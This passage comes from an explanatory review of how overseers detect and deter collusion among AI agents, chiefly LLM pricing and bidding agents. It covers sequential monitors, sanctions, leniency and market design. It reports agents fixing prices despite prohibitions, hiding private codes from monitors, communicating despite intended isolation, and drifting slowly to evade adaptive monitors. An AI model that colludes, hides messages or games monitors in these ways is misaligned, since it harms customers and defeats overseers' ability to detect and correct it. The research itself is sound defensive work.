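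More data did not lower the threshold. The researchers compared samples of 100 and 3,000 rounds from 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions. With the larger samples, the correlation that chance alone would produce fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the level exceeded by the most dependent 5 per cent of pairs fell only from 0.910 to 0.893. The preprint estimates that two colluders just below the 0.50 threshold would cost sellers about 0.5 per cent of revenue, and five would cost them 4.6 per cent.

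The clearest example of the problem is five pairs of bidding identities. Bids within a pair had correlations of up to 0.992, and the two members almost never displaced each other as the leading bidder. A conspiracy would produce the same pattern, so a screen for conspiracy would flag these pairs first, even though each pair belonged to a single operator, which is lawful.

The threshold may be too pessimistic, because nobody has shown that the remaining pairs are innocent. If some of them collude, the threshold partly reflects the collusion that the screen should catch. Builders also do not run language models, so the preprint relies on argument to connect its two halves. The measurement shows that pairwise screening would work poorly in one unusual market. A market whose honest bidders act more independently would allow a lower threshold.

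### Counting decision-makers

Lawful common control and conspiracy leave the same trace, so the preprint proposes that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market, which they could do without proving an agreement or intent.

The count uses the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. Ten bidders with equal shares give 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If five of them turn out to be one firm, the index is 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30. The researchers calculated the index for one day of Ethereum data, using each bidder's share of leading bids and grouping the bidders in three ways.

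| Counting rule | Units | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding identities | 40 | 0.066 | 15 |
| Known operators | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Known operators and groups that bid alike | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

A market that seemed to have 40 competitors was about as concentrated as one with four or five equal firms. Most of that drop came from knowing who operated which identity, and less came from bidding behaviour. Correlation separated pairs with a common operator from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.95, but the known pairs came from only six operators, and the uncertainty range is 0.75 to 0.99. Grouping identities by behaviour alone was unreliable. At one setting it split one operator's five identities and merged two separate operators.

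Counting firms does not show whether they are coordinating. Four independent firms may compete hard, and a high index does not show that anyone has lost money. The method would probably also miss the shared-model case that opens the preprint, because the researchers grouped bidders with correlations of 0.85 or more, and copies of one language model had a correlation of 0.053. To count firms that share a model, a regulator would need to know what software each firm uses.

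### What another observer could see

Whether coordination can be told from innocent behaviour always depends on what the observer can see. The dependence that no single-bidder test can find is obvious in simulation to someone who has two bidders' records. Pandey and colleagues note that a monitor with a trustworthy record of the sender's private information could compare it with the messages and would have strictly more evidence. Agents' internal activity may also differ when they coordinate. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.993 for a monitor that combines internal states with actions when all agents run on one model, and 0.854 when they run on different ones.

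The obstacle is again a lack of access. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) assumes that a monitor cannot look inside any agent it does not operate. A competition authority could order firms to hand over their bids, but it would first need a reason to do so.

Consequences offer another source of evidence. Anwar and colleagues reason that hidden content is useful only if it changes what the receiver does. They compare the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code, and define the steganographic gap as

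Δ = I_rec − I_sen

where each I is the improvement in performance that comes from seeing the message. If a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent and the sentinel's from 60 to 65, the gap is 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points. It can be large even when the text is perfectly indistinguishable from innocent text.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) applied a similar idea to logs from a simulated market. The test rewords a message without changing its meaning, then replays the decisions of the suspected partner and of an outsider in the same position. If the wording carries a private code, only the partner's action should change. The table shows the difference between the two reactions, where 0 means no difference, and the verdicts of a language model that read the messages.

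| Market (10 runs each) | Partner's reaction minus outsider's | Flagged from one colluder's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructed collusion | −0.02 | 0 | 9 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared reward, private code | 0.59 | 0 | 6 |
| Shared reward, private code and stated intention | 0.48–0.53 | 0 | 9 |

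The behavioural test detected the code in every condition that had one and raised no false alarms. It does not need the models' weights, but the overseer must have the agents' prompts and be able to rerun them. The evidence comes from one model and a scripted speaker, and the colluders did not know about the test. The test would miss a code carried by the meaning of a message. It would also miss the pair in the second row, whose members had a common interest in high prices and nothing to hide in their messages.

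According to Schroeder de Witt, the value of evidence from consequences also depends on whether the behaviour can be observed before the harm. Testing the partner's reactions could still prevent most of a cartel's overcharge, but if the hidden message is a stolen password, the receiver's first visible reaction may be the break-in.

### Collusion in the open

The language model raised nine flags in the market where nobody had told the sellers to collude, because the sellers openly discussed price floors. Denamganaï treats these flags as false alarms, but an overseer might reasonably call that conversation collusion.

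Other experiments suggest that agents often don't try to hide. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum post about simulated auctions, reports that sellers from all tested models used their chat to negotiate and enforce price floors. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 1,869 messages from 31 games in which two players had a secret channel, and found explicit talk of their alliance in every game. A monitor with access to such channels would have little to decode, but somebody has to read them. Anderson notes that there is no evidence that any agent in the Hugging Face attack tried to report or stop it.

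Collusion is harder to detect when there is no explicit plan. *Emergent price fixing* concerns agents that negotiated with each other, whereas *Oversight is Not Compliance* studied pricing agents under antitrust rules. The second paper compared the agents' private notes, their public justifications and a form on which they disclosed their conduct. The form was the most informative, but none of the three reliably revealed an agent's strategy.

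Known cases from real use are also a biased sample. Overseers can count only the collusion they have noticed, so most known cases would be unconcealed even if hidden ones were common. Laboratory experiments avoid part of this bias because the researchers control the conditions, but they cover only the models available at the time. In the tests by Dineen and colleagues, the newest and most capable model passed on secrets most reliably.

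## The view that prevention must do the work of detection

Rules, incentives and market design can take effect before any agent has colluded. People who would rely on these measures argue that if price tests need long records, and some collusion leaves no usable sign in messages or activations, an overseer should make collusion unprofitable or hard to start. The overseer then does not have to prove what an agent intended, and customers do not pay an overcharge while evidence accumulates.

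*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, takes this view furthest. In its experiments, pricing agents running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude tacitly even when instructed not to. The researchers could steer the agents' reasoning towards collusion or competition without a second language model detecting the difference in the text. They argue that enforcement after the fact depends on somebody being able to observe violations, and that firms should have to certify an agent's behaviour in representative tests before it makes market decisions. But such tests could miss collusion, because pricing programs that collude with the partners they trained with may stop when a tester pairs them with others.

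Others expect some agents to try to collude and want to remove the profit. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a sufficient condition for deterrence:

p · S ≥ Δπ

A sanction deters collusion when pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that evidence of collusion triggers a sanction, and S is the expected loss from that sanction. This works even if the agents don't respect the rule, as long as they seek profit. If collusion earns $100 a round and the overseer notices one case in ten, a sanction worth $1,000 is enough. A large S can therefore make up for a small p, but no sanction works if p is zero.

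### Human measures, applied to agents

Idowu and colleagues sort anti-cartel measures into five groups and ask what the equivalent of each would be for AI agents. Their mapping is conceptual, and they run no tests of their own.

A developer can sanction a learning agent that colludes by subtracting from its reward. A platform can take away the agent's tools or its channels to other agents, or bar it from valuable trades temporarily or permanently. Chica and colleagues (2024), cited by Idowu and colleagues, simulated Q-learning programs with a penalty for pricing above the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Outside a simulation, it is harder to attribute collusion to a particular agent. When prices rise because several agents respond to one another, there may be no single decision to punish. A developer can also evade a ban by changing one per cent of a model's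 parameters and entering it again as a new agent. Because the line between collusion and cooperation is unclear, harsh penalties may deter both.

**Leniency and whistleblowing.** In human cartels, the first member to confess can escape the fine. A platform could likewise spare the first agent that abandons a collusive pattern and hands over its logs, and give smaller benefits for later reports. It could also pay trading agents a bounty for reports that prove correct, or run agents solely to look for collusion. Banerjee (2023) proposed a version for pricing programs, in which the regulator guarantees revenue to a seller that breaks from a cartel by cutting its price, if its rivals retaliate. If the sellers respond to the promise, one cuts its price at once and the regulator never has to pay.

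Agents could abuse such schemes by falsely accusing rivals, or by taking turns to collude and confess. A program that learned to charge high prices by trial and error may also have nothing to confess, because it contains nothing that corresponds to an agreement. Results so far are discouraging. In the experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, the ordinary agents were told to flag suspicious behaviour but flagged nobody.

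Banerjee's guarantee also assumes that fear of retaliation keeps prices high. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, the researchers cloned a running market, forced one seller in the clone to cut its price, and compared its rival's next price with that rival's price in the original. Small language models trained against a rival that copied their last price kept prices high when paired with their own copies, but did not react to a price cut. Models trained against a rival that undercut them could earn the same profits, but in four of nine training runs they matched price cuts closely enough to make undercutting unprofitable. A guarantee might break up the pairs that match cuts. The other pairs keep prices high without any threat of retaliation, so a guarantee would give them no new reason to undercut.

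Idowu and colleagues propose that platforms log messages, actions and changes to memory from the start, and audit both at random and on suspicion, so that agents cannot learn when they are safe from an audit. An auditor could replay an episode without the messages to see whether the coordination persists. The familiar difficulty is that agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating.

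A platform can design its market to make collusion harder. It can withhold the information that colluders need to check on each other by using sealed bids, publishing prices late or only as averages, and changing the names under which agents meet. It can also admit new sellers and mix different kinds of agent. But withholding information also makes legitimate cooperation harder, and agents may signal through the timing of their actions instead. Agents can also get around attempts to separate them. In July 2026, OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate.

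In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured which kinds of variety matter. Their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1 except where the table lists another model. "Patient" sellers had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
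| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, data or type of algorithm weakened collusion, while a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding a third seller did not weaken collusion either. Buying models from different companies may not be enough to prevent it, since mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

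**Governance** measures cover the people and procedures around the agents. Firms would document how they built and tuned an agent, release it in stages, and keep the team that tunes it for profit away from the thresholds for detecting collusion. A person would have the power to shut it down. But people cannot review millions of interactions a day, and agents can change their behaviour in hours, while rules take years to change. Responsibility may also be unclear when one company trains a model, another tunes it and a third runs the platform.

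### Fines in a Cournot market

In a Cournot market, named after the economist who described it in 1838, firms choose how much to produce, and the price follows from total output. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues adapted a version by Lin and colleagues (2024) with two firms and two products. The price of each product is

P = α − Q/β

where Q is the two firms' combined output. Suppose that α is 100 and β is 2, as Lin and colleagues had it, and that each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed at its rival. If they compete, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices are about $63, and each firm earns about $1,440 a round. If each leaves its dearer product to the other, it makes 60 units of the cheaper one, sells them at $70 and earns $1,800. Dividing the market is therefore worth about $360 a round to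 each firm.

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. They had access to up to 30 past rounds and their own notes, but could not message each other. The researchers made 90 runs under each of three regimes. One had no rule, and in another the prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and mentioned possible monitoring.

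Under the third regime, a simple program checked the public record for simultaneous changes in output, unusually similar output, concentration and specialisation. A suspected firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit and, as a last resort, a suspension. Every round, each firm received a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to return to good standing.

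The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the competitive level. In the example above, a complete division of the market would count as severe.

| Average over 90 runs | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
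| Runs with mild collusion (grade 1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition made no reliable difference, and in the pairing where both firms used GPT-5 Mini, the average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The enforced rules lowered the grade in all six pairings.

This is good evidence that enforcement changed the firms' behaviour, but weaker evidence that customers benefited. The fines and the grades both depend on concentration and specialisation, so a firm could improve its grade by making some of each product while still holding back output. Profit, a better check, fell by 16 per cent, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the fines themselves. The notices also included advice to diversify, and the main comparison does not separate its effect from that of the fines.

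The regime also relied on detection to prevent collusion. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, first stepping in around round 5 on average. About 43 runs ended with only mild collusion, and in at least 34 of those the program had warned or fined at least one firm. In these runs, it may have stopped collusion early or accused firms that were competing. The experiment included no firms known to be honest, so it could not measure how often the program accused firms wrongly.

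### A penalty that follows prices

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a penalty that depends on prices alone. Two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods. They saw past prices and their own sales and profit, but could not communicate. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.93. A cautious prompt told the agents to avoid anything that undermined profitability. An exploratory prompt encouraged risky tests and said that lower prices sell more.

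Garra made seven runs with each prompt under four conditions: no intervention, a warning that a regulator was monitoring the market, a penalty that the agents knew nothing about, and a third seller that charged random prices close to 1.47. The penalty for each seller in period t was

φ_t · X_t, with X_t = 0.9 · X_{t−1} + 0.15 · (p_t − 1.47) · q_t

where p is the seller's price and q the quantity it sold. X is a running total of overcharges that loses a tenth of its value each period, and prices below 1.47 add nothing to it. The factor φ stands for the probability of detection. It is zero before period 25 and then at least 2 per cent. It grows once the average price of the last 25 periods has covered more than a fifth of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price, and a sudden price rise adds to it.

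The next table applies the formula to an invented case in which both sellers charge 1.73 for 50 periods and then return to the competitive price.

| Period | Price | Penalty per seller | Profit left per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.73 | 0 | 31.2 |
| 25 | 1.73 | 4.8 | 26.4 |
| 50 | 1.73 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| 51 | 1.47 | 4.4 | 17.9 |
| 60 | 1.47 | 0.8 | 21.5 |
| 75 | 1.47 | 0.0 | 22.3 |

The penalty still applies after the offence has ended. In period 51, both sellers charge the competitive price but earn their lowest profit so far. An agent that does not know about the penalty could take this low profit as a reason to raise its price again.

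In the actual runs with the cautious prompt, prices without intervention stayed well above the competitive level even after they had settled. With the warning, they generally stayed above that level, but by less. With the penalty, they hovered around it after an early adjustment period. Penalties shrank as prices fell, and averaged 4.7 per cent of gross profit over the last 50 periods.

| Last 50 periods | Average price, cautious prompt | Runs above competitive level | Average price, exploratory prompt | Runs above competitive level |
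|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | 4 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | 2 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

With the third seller in the market, the competitive price for the other two is lower, at 1.39.

The warning had a greater effect here than the written prohibition had in the Cournot market, at least with the cautious prompt. Keppo and colleagues also report that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. Written rules evidently influence some models in some markets, but that is too little to rely on.

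Prices fell under the penalty even though its formula still made moderate collusion more profitable than competing. Two sellers that both kept their price at 1.65 would each have earned about 26.9 per period after the penalty, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. Prices may have fallen because a seller that undercuts alone gains sales and also reduces its own penalty. The result could also be due to chance, since the experiment used a single model and seven runs per condition, and Garra calls the results exploratory.

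The regulator in this experiment also knew the sellers' costs exactly. Suppose it believed the unit cost was 1.00 when it was really 1.20. Honest competition would then lead to a price of about 1.65, and the penalty would take about a tenth of each honest seller's profit.

The random third seller lowered prices the most and required no detection. But somebody would have to run that business and bear any losses. Garra also points out that prices below the competitive level may reflect excessive pressure rather than a healthy market.

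### How much detection each measure needs

In the Cournot example, where dividing the market earns a firm $360 a round, the lowest fine is 35 per cent of $1,800, or $630. It deters a firm only if the chance of a fine in any round is at least 57 per cent. The highest fine is the full $1,800, and a 20 per cent chance of it is enough to deter a firm.

These fines apply to the current round, so a firm keeps what it earned before the overseer noticed. A late fine has to cover the accumulated gain, and the firm must still exist and be able to pay it. After 100 undetected rounds the gain is $36,000, and if the firm had an even chance of escaping detection, the fine would have to be $72,000. Such a fine does nothing for customers who have already overpaid, but it may persuade other firms to choose their pricing agents more carefully. The agents are unlikely to learn from it if their record of the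 market goes back only 30 rounds.

| Measure | What the overseer must know | How late it can come |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, delayed price data, varied agents | That this kind of market is prone to collusion | Best before trading starts |
| Certification | How the agent behaves in tests | Before deployment, and again after each update |
| Penalty on high prices | Prices, sales and the competitive price | Within a few periods, or the overcharge grows |
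| Fine for collusion | That a firm broke a rule, and which firm | While the firm can still pay |
| Leniency | Enough to make members fear discovery, and to check a report | While members still have something to fear |

Leniency requires authorities to gather less direct evidence than a fine does, because cartel members supply it. But leniency depends on the threat of a fine. Where tacit collusion is lawful, a firm whose agents have gradually arrived at high prices has no offence to confess and faces no fine. The measures in the first three rows are more promising for tacit collusion because they do not require proof of an agreement, although a penalty on high prices still requires a good estimate of what prices would be under competition.

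### Registers of agents and their principals

A fine or a grant of immunity has to go to someone, and an agent's account name may not reveal who that is. A register could record each agent's operator, model and version, the firm it acts for, and any earlier agent it was copied from. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues discuss a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues (2025) to give agents identities that nobody can forge and to keep a permanent record of their activity.

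A register would mainly shorten the response. Suppose six of the ten response days in the invented price cartel were spent finding out who controlled the accounts. At an overcharge of $100,000 a day, a register that already listed this information would save customers $600,000.

A register could also make screening more accurate. An investigator could use it to immediately dismiss pairs of bidders run by the same operator, like those in the Ethereum auctions, and look for coordination between separate firms.

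Registering agents under the firms they act for would partly solve the problem of altered copies. If penalties and past violations stay with the firm, it gains little by changing a few of an agent's parameters and renaming it. The firm could still hide behind a shell company, or leave the agent unregistered unless platforms refuse to trade with unregistered agents. Agents that hire other agents would complicate the record further.

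Rivals should probably not see all the identifying information about each other's agents. A pricing agent that knows its competitor runs on the same model may find it easier to predict the competitor's moves, and tacit collusion depends on such predictions. A platform could identify traders to each other only by pseudonyms that change over time, while giving overseers their real identities. Overseers would then know whose logs to request, but would still need the logs to establish what the agents did.

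## How fast a monitor can be without too many false alarms

Fines, penalties and audits depend on an overseer noticing that something is wrong, and noticing sooner usually means accepting more false alarms. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1920s, originally for quality control in factories, and call the problem quickest change detection.

The monitor receives observations one at a time, such as a day's price or a message. Before onset the observations follow one probability distribution, f₀, and from onset they follow another, f₁. The time of onset is unknown, and onset may never come. After each observation the monitor either raises the alarm or waits for the next observation.

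### Adding up the evidence

The standard rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total W and raises the alarm when W passes a threshold:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ln(f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n)))

Here x_n is the latest observation. The logarithm is positive if that observation is more likely under collusion than under innocence, and negative if it is less likely.

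Suppose a text monitor marks 10 per cent of honest agents' messages and 30 per cent of colluders' messages as suspicious. A suspicious message is three times as likely under collusion, so it adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the score. An ordinary message is slightly less likely under collusion (70 against 90 per cent), so it subtracts 0.25. In the run below, the threshold is 3 and collusion begins with message 6.

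| Message | Marked as | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | Suspicious | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | Ordinary | −0.25 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Ordinary | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Ordinary | −0.25 | 0.34 |
| 6 | Suspicious | +1.10 | 1.44 |
| 7 | Suspicious | +1.10 | 2.54 |
| 8 | Ordinary | −0.25 | 2.29 |
| 9 | Suspicious | +1.10 | 3.39 (alarm) |

The total never falls below zero. Otherwise, a long honest record would push an agent's total far below zero, and the monitor would need much more evidence to raise an alarm later. The alarm comes early, at the fourth message of the collusion, because three of those four messages happened to be suspicious.

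### The shortest achievable delay

Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in their overview *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that a CUSUM threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations between false alarms when nobody colludes. The threshold of 3 above therefore guarantees an average of only about 20 messages between false alarms.

In 1971, Gary Lorden proved that for large γ the shortest achievable delay is about

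ln(γ) / D

This is the average delay when collusion begins at the worst possible moment, for example when the running total is at zero. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀, which is the average evidence each observation adds once collusion has begun. In the example it is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.15. CUSUM achieves this delay in the limit, so no other rule can do much better with the same observations.

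If γ = 10,000 and D = 0.01, the detection delay is about ln(10,000)/0.01 = 921 observations. A monitor that checks prices daily would have a delay of about 2.5 years and a false alarm every 27 years, while one that checks one message a second would have a delay of about 15 minutes and a false alarm every 2.8 hours.

The formula overestimates the delay at this γ because it is accurate only in the limit of large γ. When each observation adds little evidence, the threshold ln γ leaves far more than γ observations between false alarms, so an overseer can lower it. For normally distributed observations, a threshold tuned to give exactly one false alarm per 10,000 observations on average cuts the delay from 921 observations to about 370, or one year of daily prices.

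The next table applies both calculations to an invented cartel. The price varies randomly from day to day with a standard deviation of $1, and the cartel raises the average. For a shift of this kind, D is half the square of the rise. The last column shows the overcharge to a customer who buys one unit a day, rounded to the nearest $5.

| Price rise | D | Delay by the formula | Delay with a tuned threshold | Overcharge before the alarm |
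|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cents | 0.1 | 92 days | 59 days | $25 |
| 14 cents | 0.01 | 921 days | 367 days | $50 |
| 4.5 cents | 0.001 | 9,210 days | 1,680 days | $75 |
| 1.4 cents | 0.0001 | 92,100 days | 4,640 days | $65 |

Under the formula, halving the price rise quadruples the delay, and the delay grows without limit as D approaches zero. With the tuned threshold, the delay levels off near 10,000 days, but only because chance alarms occur about that often. At D = 0, the monitor cannot distinguish collusion from innocent behaviour, so all its alarms are due to chance.

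Tolerating more false alarms saves little time. To halve the delay in the formula, an overseer would have to accept a false alarm every 100 observations instead of every 10,000. Observations that carry twice as much evidence would also halve it, without any extra false alarms. The regret test behaves similarly, since raising the permitted chance of a wrong verdict from 5 to 50 per cent would save less than half of its rounds. An overseer who watches 1,000 groups and wants no more false alarms in total than from one group must raise γ from 10,000 to 10 million for each. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, it grows by only 75 per cent.

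Actual monitors are much slower than the theoretical minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how soon detectors notice that a language model has started making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. Collusion is a different problem, but a collusion monitor with an imperfect score would be slower for the same reason.

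### Live alarms for groups of agents

Few researchers have measured detection delay for collusion among language-model agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* leaves sequential detection to future work. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* proposes a detector with a fixed limit on false alarms and an adversary that adapts to the detector, but its results are placeholders.

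*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports a live alarm that checks the agents' probe scores after each of four rounds of discussion. It caught 93 per cent of collusion attempts before the vote, with false alarms in 0.8 per cent of honest discussions. It usually went off in the round in which the colluders received their instructions, which is as early as possible. But the probe reacts mainly to the instruction, so we can infer little from this result about how quickly it would detect agents that drift into collusion on their own.

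*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a study of a different kind of group misconduct among AI agents in finance, measured how early two monitors gave warning. Each received 400 decisions per step and raised false alarms in at most 5 per cent of clean runs. A monitor that counted prohibited actions gave warning a median of 12 steps before the violation, compared with 65 steps for one that compared the whole mix of actions with the expected mix. The researchers had built the runs so that the mix of permitted actions shifted first, and the gain depends on the misconduct having a visible build-up like this. An intrusion may well have one, but a pricing agent that simply stops undercutting its rival may not.

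### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 groups of agents colludes, and that a monitor catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest groups. Among 100,000 groups, 100 collude and the monitor catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest groups. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts are real, or about 8 per cent. In general,

share of alerts that are real = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·a)

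where π is the share of groups that collude (the base rate), d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest groups.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect for monitors that look for hijacked agents, which follow an attacker's instructions instead of their user's. One detector had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked. The share of its alerts that were real ranged from 4 to 12 per cent, depending on how many of the honest sessions looked suspicious. In the eleven published evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share.

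Security teams already deal with many false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts related to real attacks. People who dismiss so many false alerts may also dismiss a real one by mistake.

Nobody knows the base rate for collusion, and it probably varies widely between settings. If 1 in 10 groups colluded, 91 per cent of the same monitor's alerts would be real. Experiments in which pricing agents settled on high prices without being told to suggest that the rate in some markets could be closer to 1 in 10. False alarms are a greater obstacle for a developer watching millions of coding agents, almost none of which collude.

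### Cheap tests before costly ones

An overseer can run a monitor that uses few resources on every group, then send its alerts to a more thorough monitor that uses more. Suppose the thorough monitor confirms 90 per cent of the real alerts in the example and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the false ones. It then confirms 81 real alerts and about 20 false ones, so about four in five confirmed alerts are real. The thorough monitor runs on 1,089 groups instead of 100,000, but it misses 9 of the 90 colluding groups that the first monitor caught.

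This calculation assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. If both tend to flag honest agents that coordinate in private, the thorough monitor will confirm many of the false alerts. Coarse scores also limit how low the false-alarm rate can go. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that no threshold can bring the rate below the share of harmless cases that get the highest possible score. A language model that gives 10 out of 10 to one honest group in 100 will therefore wrongly flag at least 1 per cent of honest groups.

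Existing systems use stages mainly to save money. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue agents, fixed rules classified 74 per cent of the agents' steps and a language model classified the rest. When the proportion of rogue agents rose from 1 to 20 per cent, the share of steps sent to the language model rose by less than 2 percentage points, so costs would stay predictable even if the proportion of rogue agents were unknown.

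Testing in stages can also save time if the later test produces stronger evidence. Suppose an overseer screens public prices with D = 0.01 and opens an inquiry at a low threshold, one that honest sellers cross once in 100 observations. By the formula, reaching that threshold takes about 460 observations. If the inquiry gives access to every seller's bids and messages, with D = 0.5, reaching the standard of one false alarm in 10,000 takes about 18 more. The total is around 480 observations, instead of the 921 needed with prices alone. The price screen may also give a competition authority the grounds it needs to demand those records. *SafeDream* (2026) applies the same idea to attacks that unfold over a conversation. It runs CUSUM on a risk score for each turn and starts a more demanding check when the total nears the alarm threshold.

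### Unknown, adaptive and drifting behaviour

CUSUM requires a description of how agents behave once collusion begins, which an overseer rarely has. In the message example, the monitor is set to detect colluders who write suspicious messages 30 per cent of the time. If the colluders do so only 15 per cent of the time, which is still above the honest rate, each message lowers the total by 0.05 on average. The total then keeps falling back to zero, and the alarm may take a very long time. The total tends to rise only when the colluders' rate is above about 19 per cent. An overseer can assume a fainter signal to catch more kinds of collusion, but the monitor will then react more slowly to blatant collusion.

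Lorden's result also assumes that the behaviour after onset does not depend on the monitor. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an adversary that knows γ and chooses how far to depart from normal behaviour. By staying close enough to normal, the adversary can make the detection delay grow in proportion to γ rather than to its logarithm. Stricter limits on false alarms then make detection much slower.

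A faint deviation also earns less per day, but it may earn more in total before the alarm. In the table of price rises, the cartel that adds 4.5 cents overcharges customers by about three times as much in total before the alarm as the one that adds 45 cents. This takes 28 times as long, so an impatient firm might prefer the larger rise. If overseers withdraw the agents they catch, those that raise prices only slightly will tend to remain, even if no agent knows about the monitor.

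Normal behaviour changes too. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation in which five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. A monitor with a fixed baseline repeatedly raised false alarms because the agents were learning. A monitor that compared each step with the previous 200 avoided most of these. The researchers then had one agent start giving a meaningless stock phrase in up to 75 per cent of its replies. The adaptive monitor detected this change when it happened within 10 steps, but mostly missed it when it was spread over 800, because the baseline shifted along with the agent's behaviour. The slow change did lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

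Helm and colleagues prove that an agent can exploit any adaptive baseline of this type by changing slowly enough, and they conjecture that the same dilemma applies to every monitor. A cartel that raised prices gradually over several years would benefit in the same way. An overseer could run a fixed monitor alongside an adaptive one and have people examine the cases that only the fixed one flags, but many of those would be ordinary learning or inflation.

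The monitor's own scores may also drift, for example after an update to the language model that produces them. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared ways to detect this. The common method of repeating an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores raised a false alarm in 67 to 75 per cent of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with about 3 per cent for a test designed for continuous use. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adds that successive interactions with a language model depend on one another, whereas the simplest theory assumes independent observations. Ten messages that repeat the same suspicious remark provide less evidence than ten separate remarks, and a monitor that gives every repeat full weight will raise more false alarms than its threshold was set to allow.

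## How quickly price collusion forms and how long it goes unnoticed

A fast monitor is most useful where collusion starts quickly and would otherwise last for years. Experiments give some idea of how soon pricing agents start to collude. Evidence on how long collusion goes undiscovered comes from only a few real cases, and in the best known of them, people or older kinds of software set the prices.

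### Price floors by the third round

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game. In this game, sellers of the same product each set a price, and buyers go to the cheapest.

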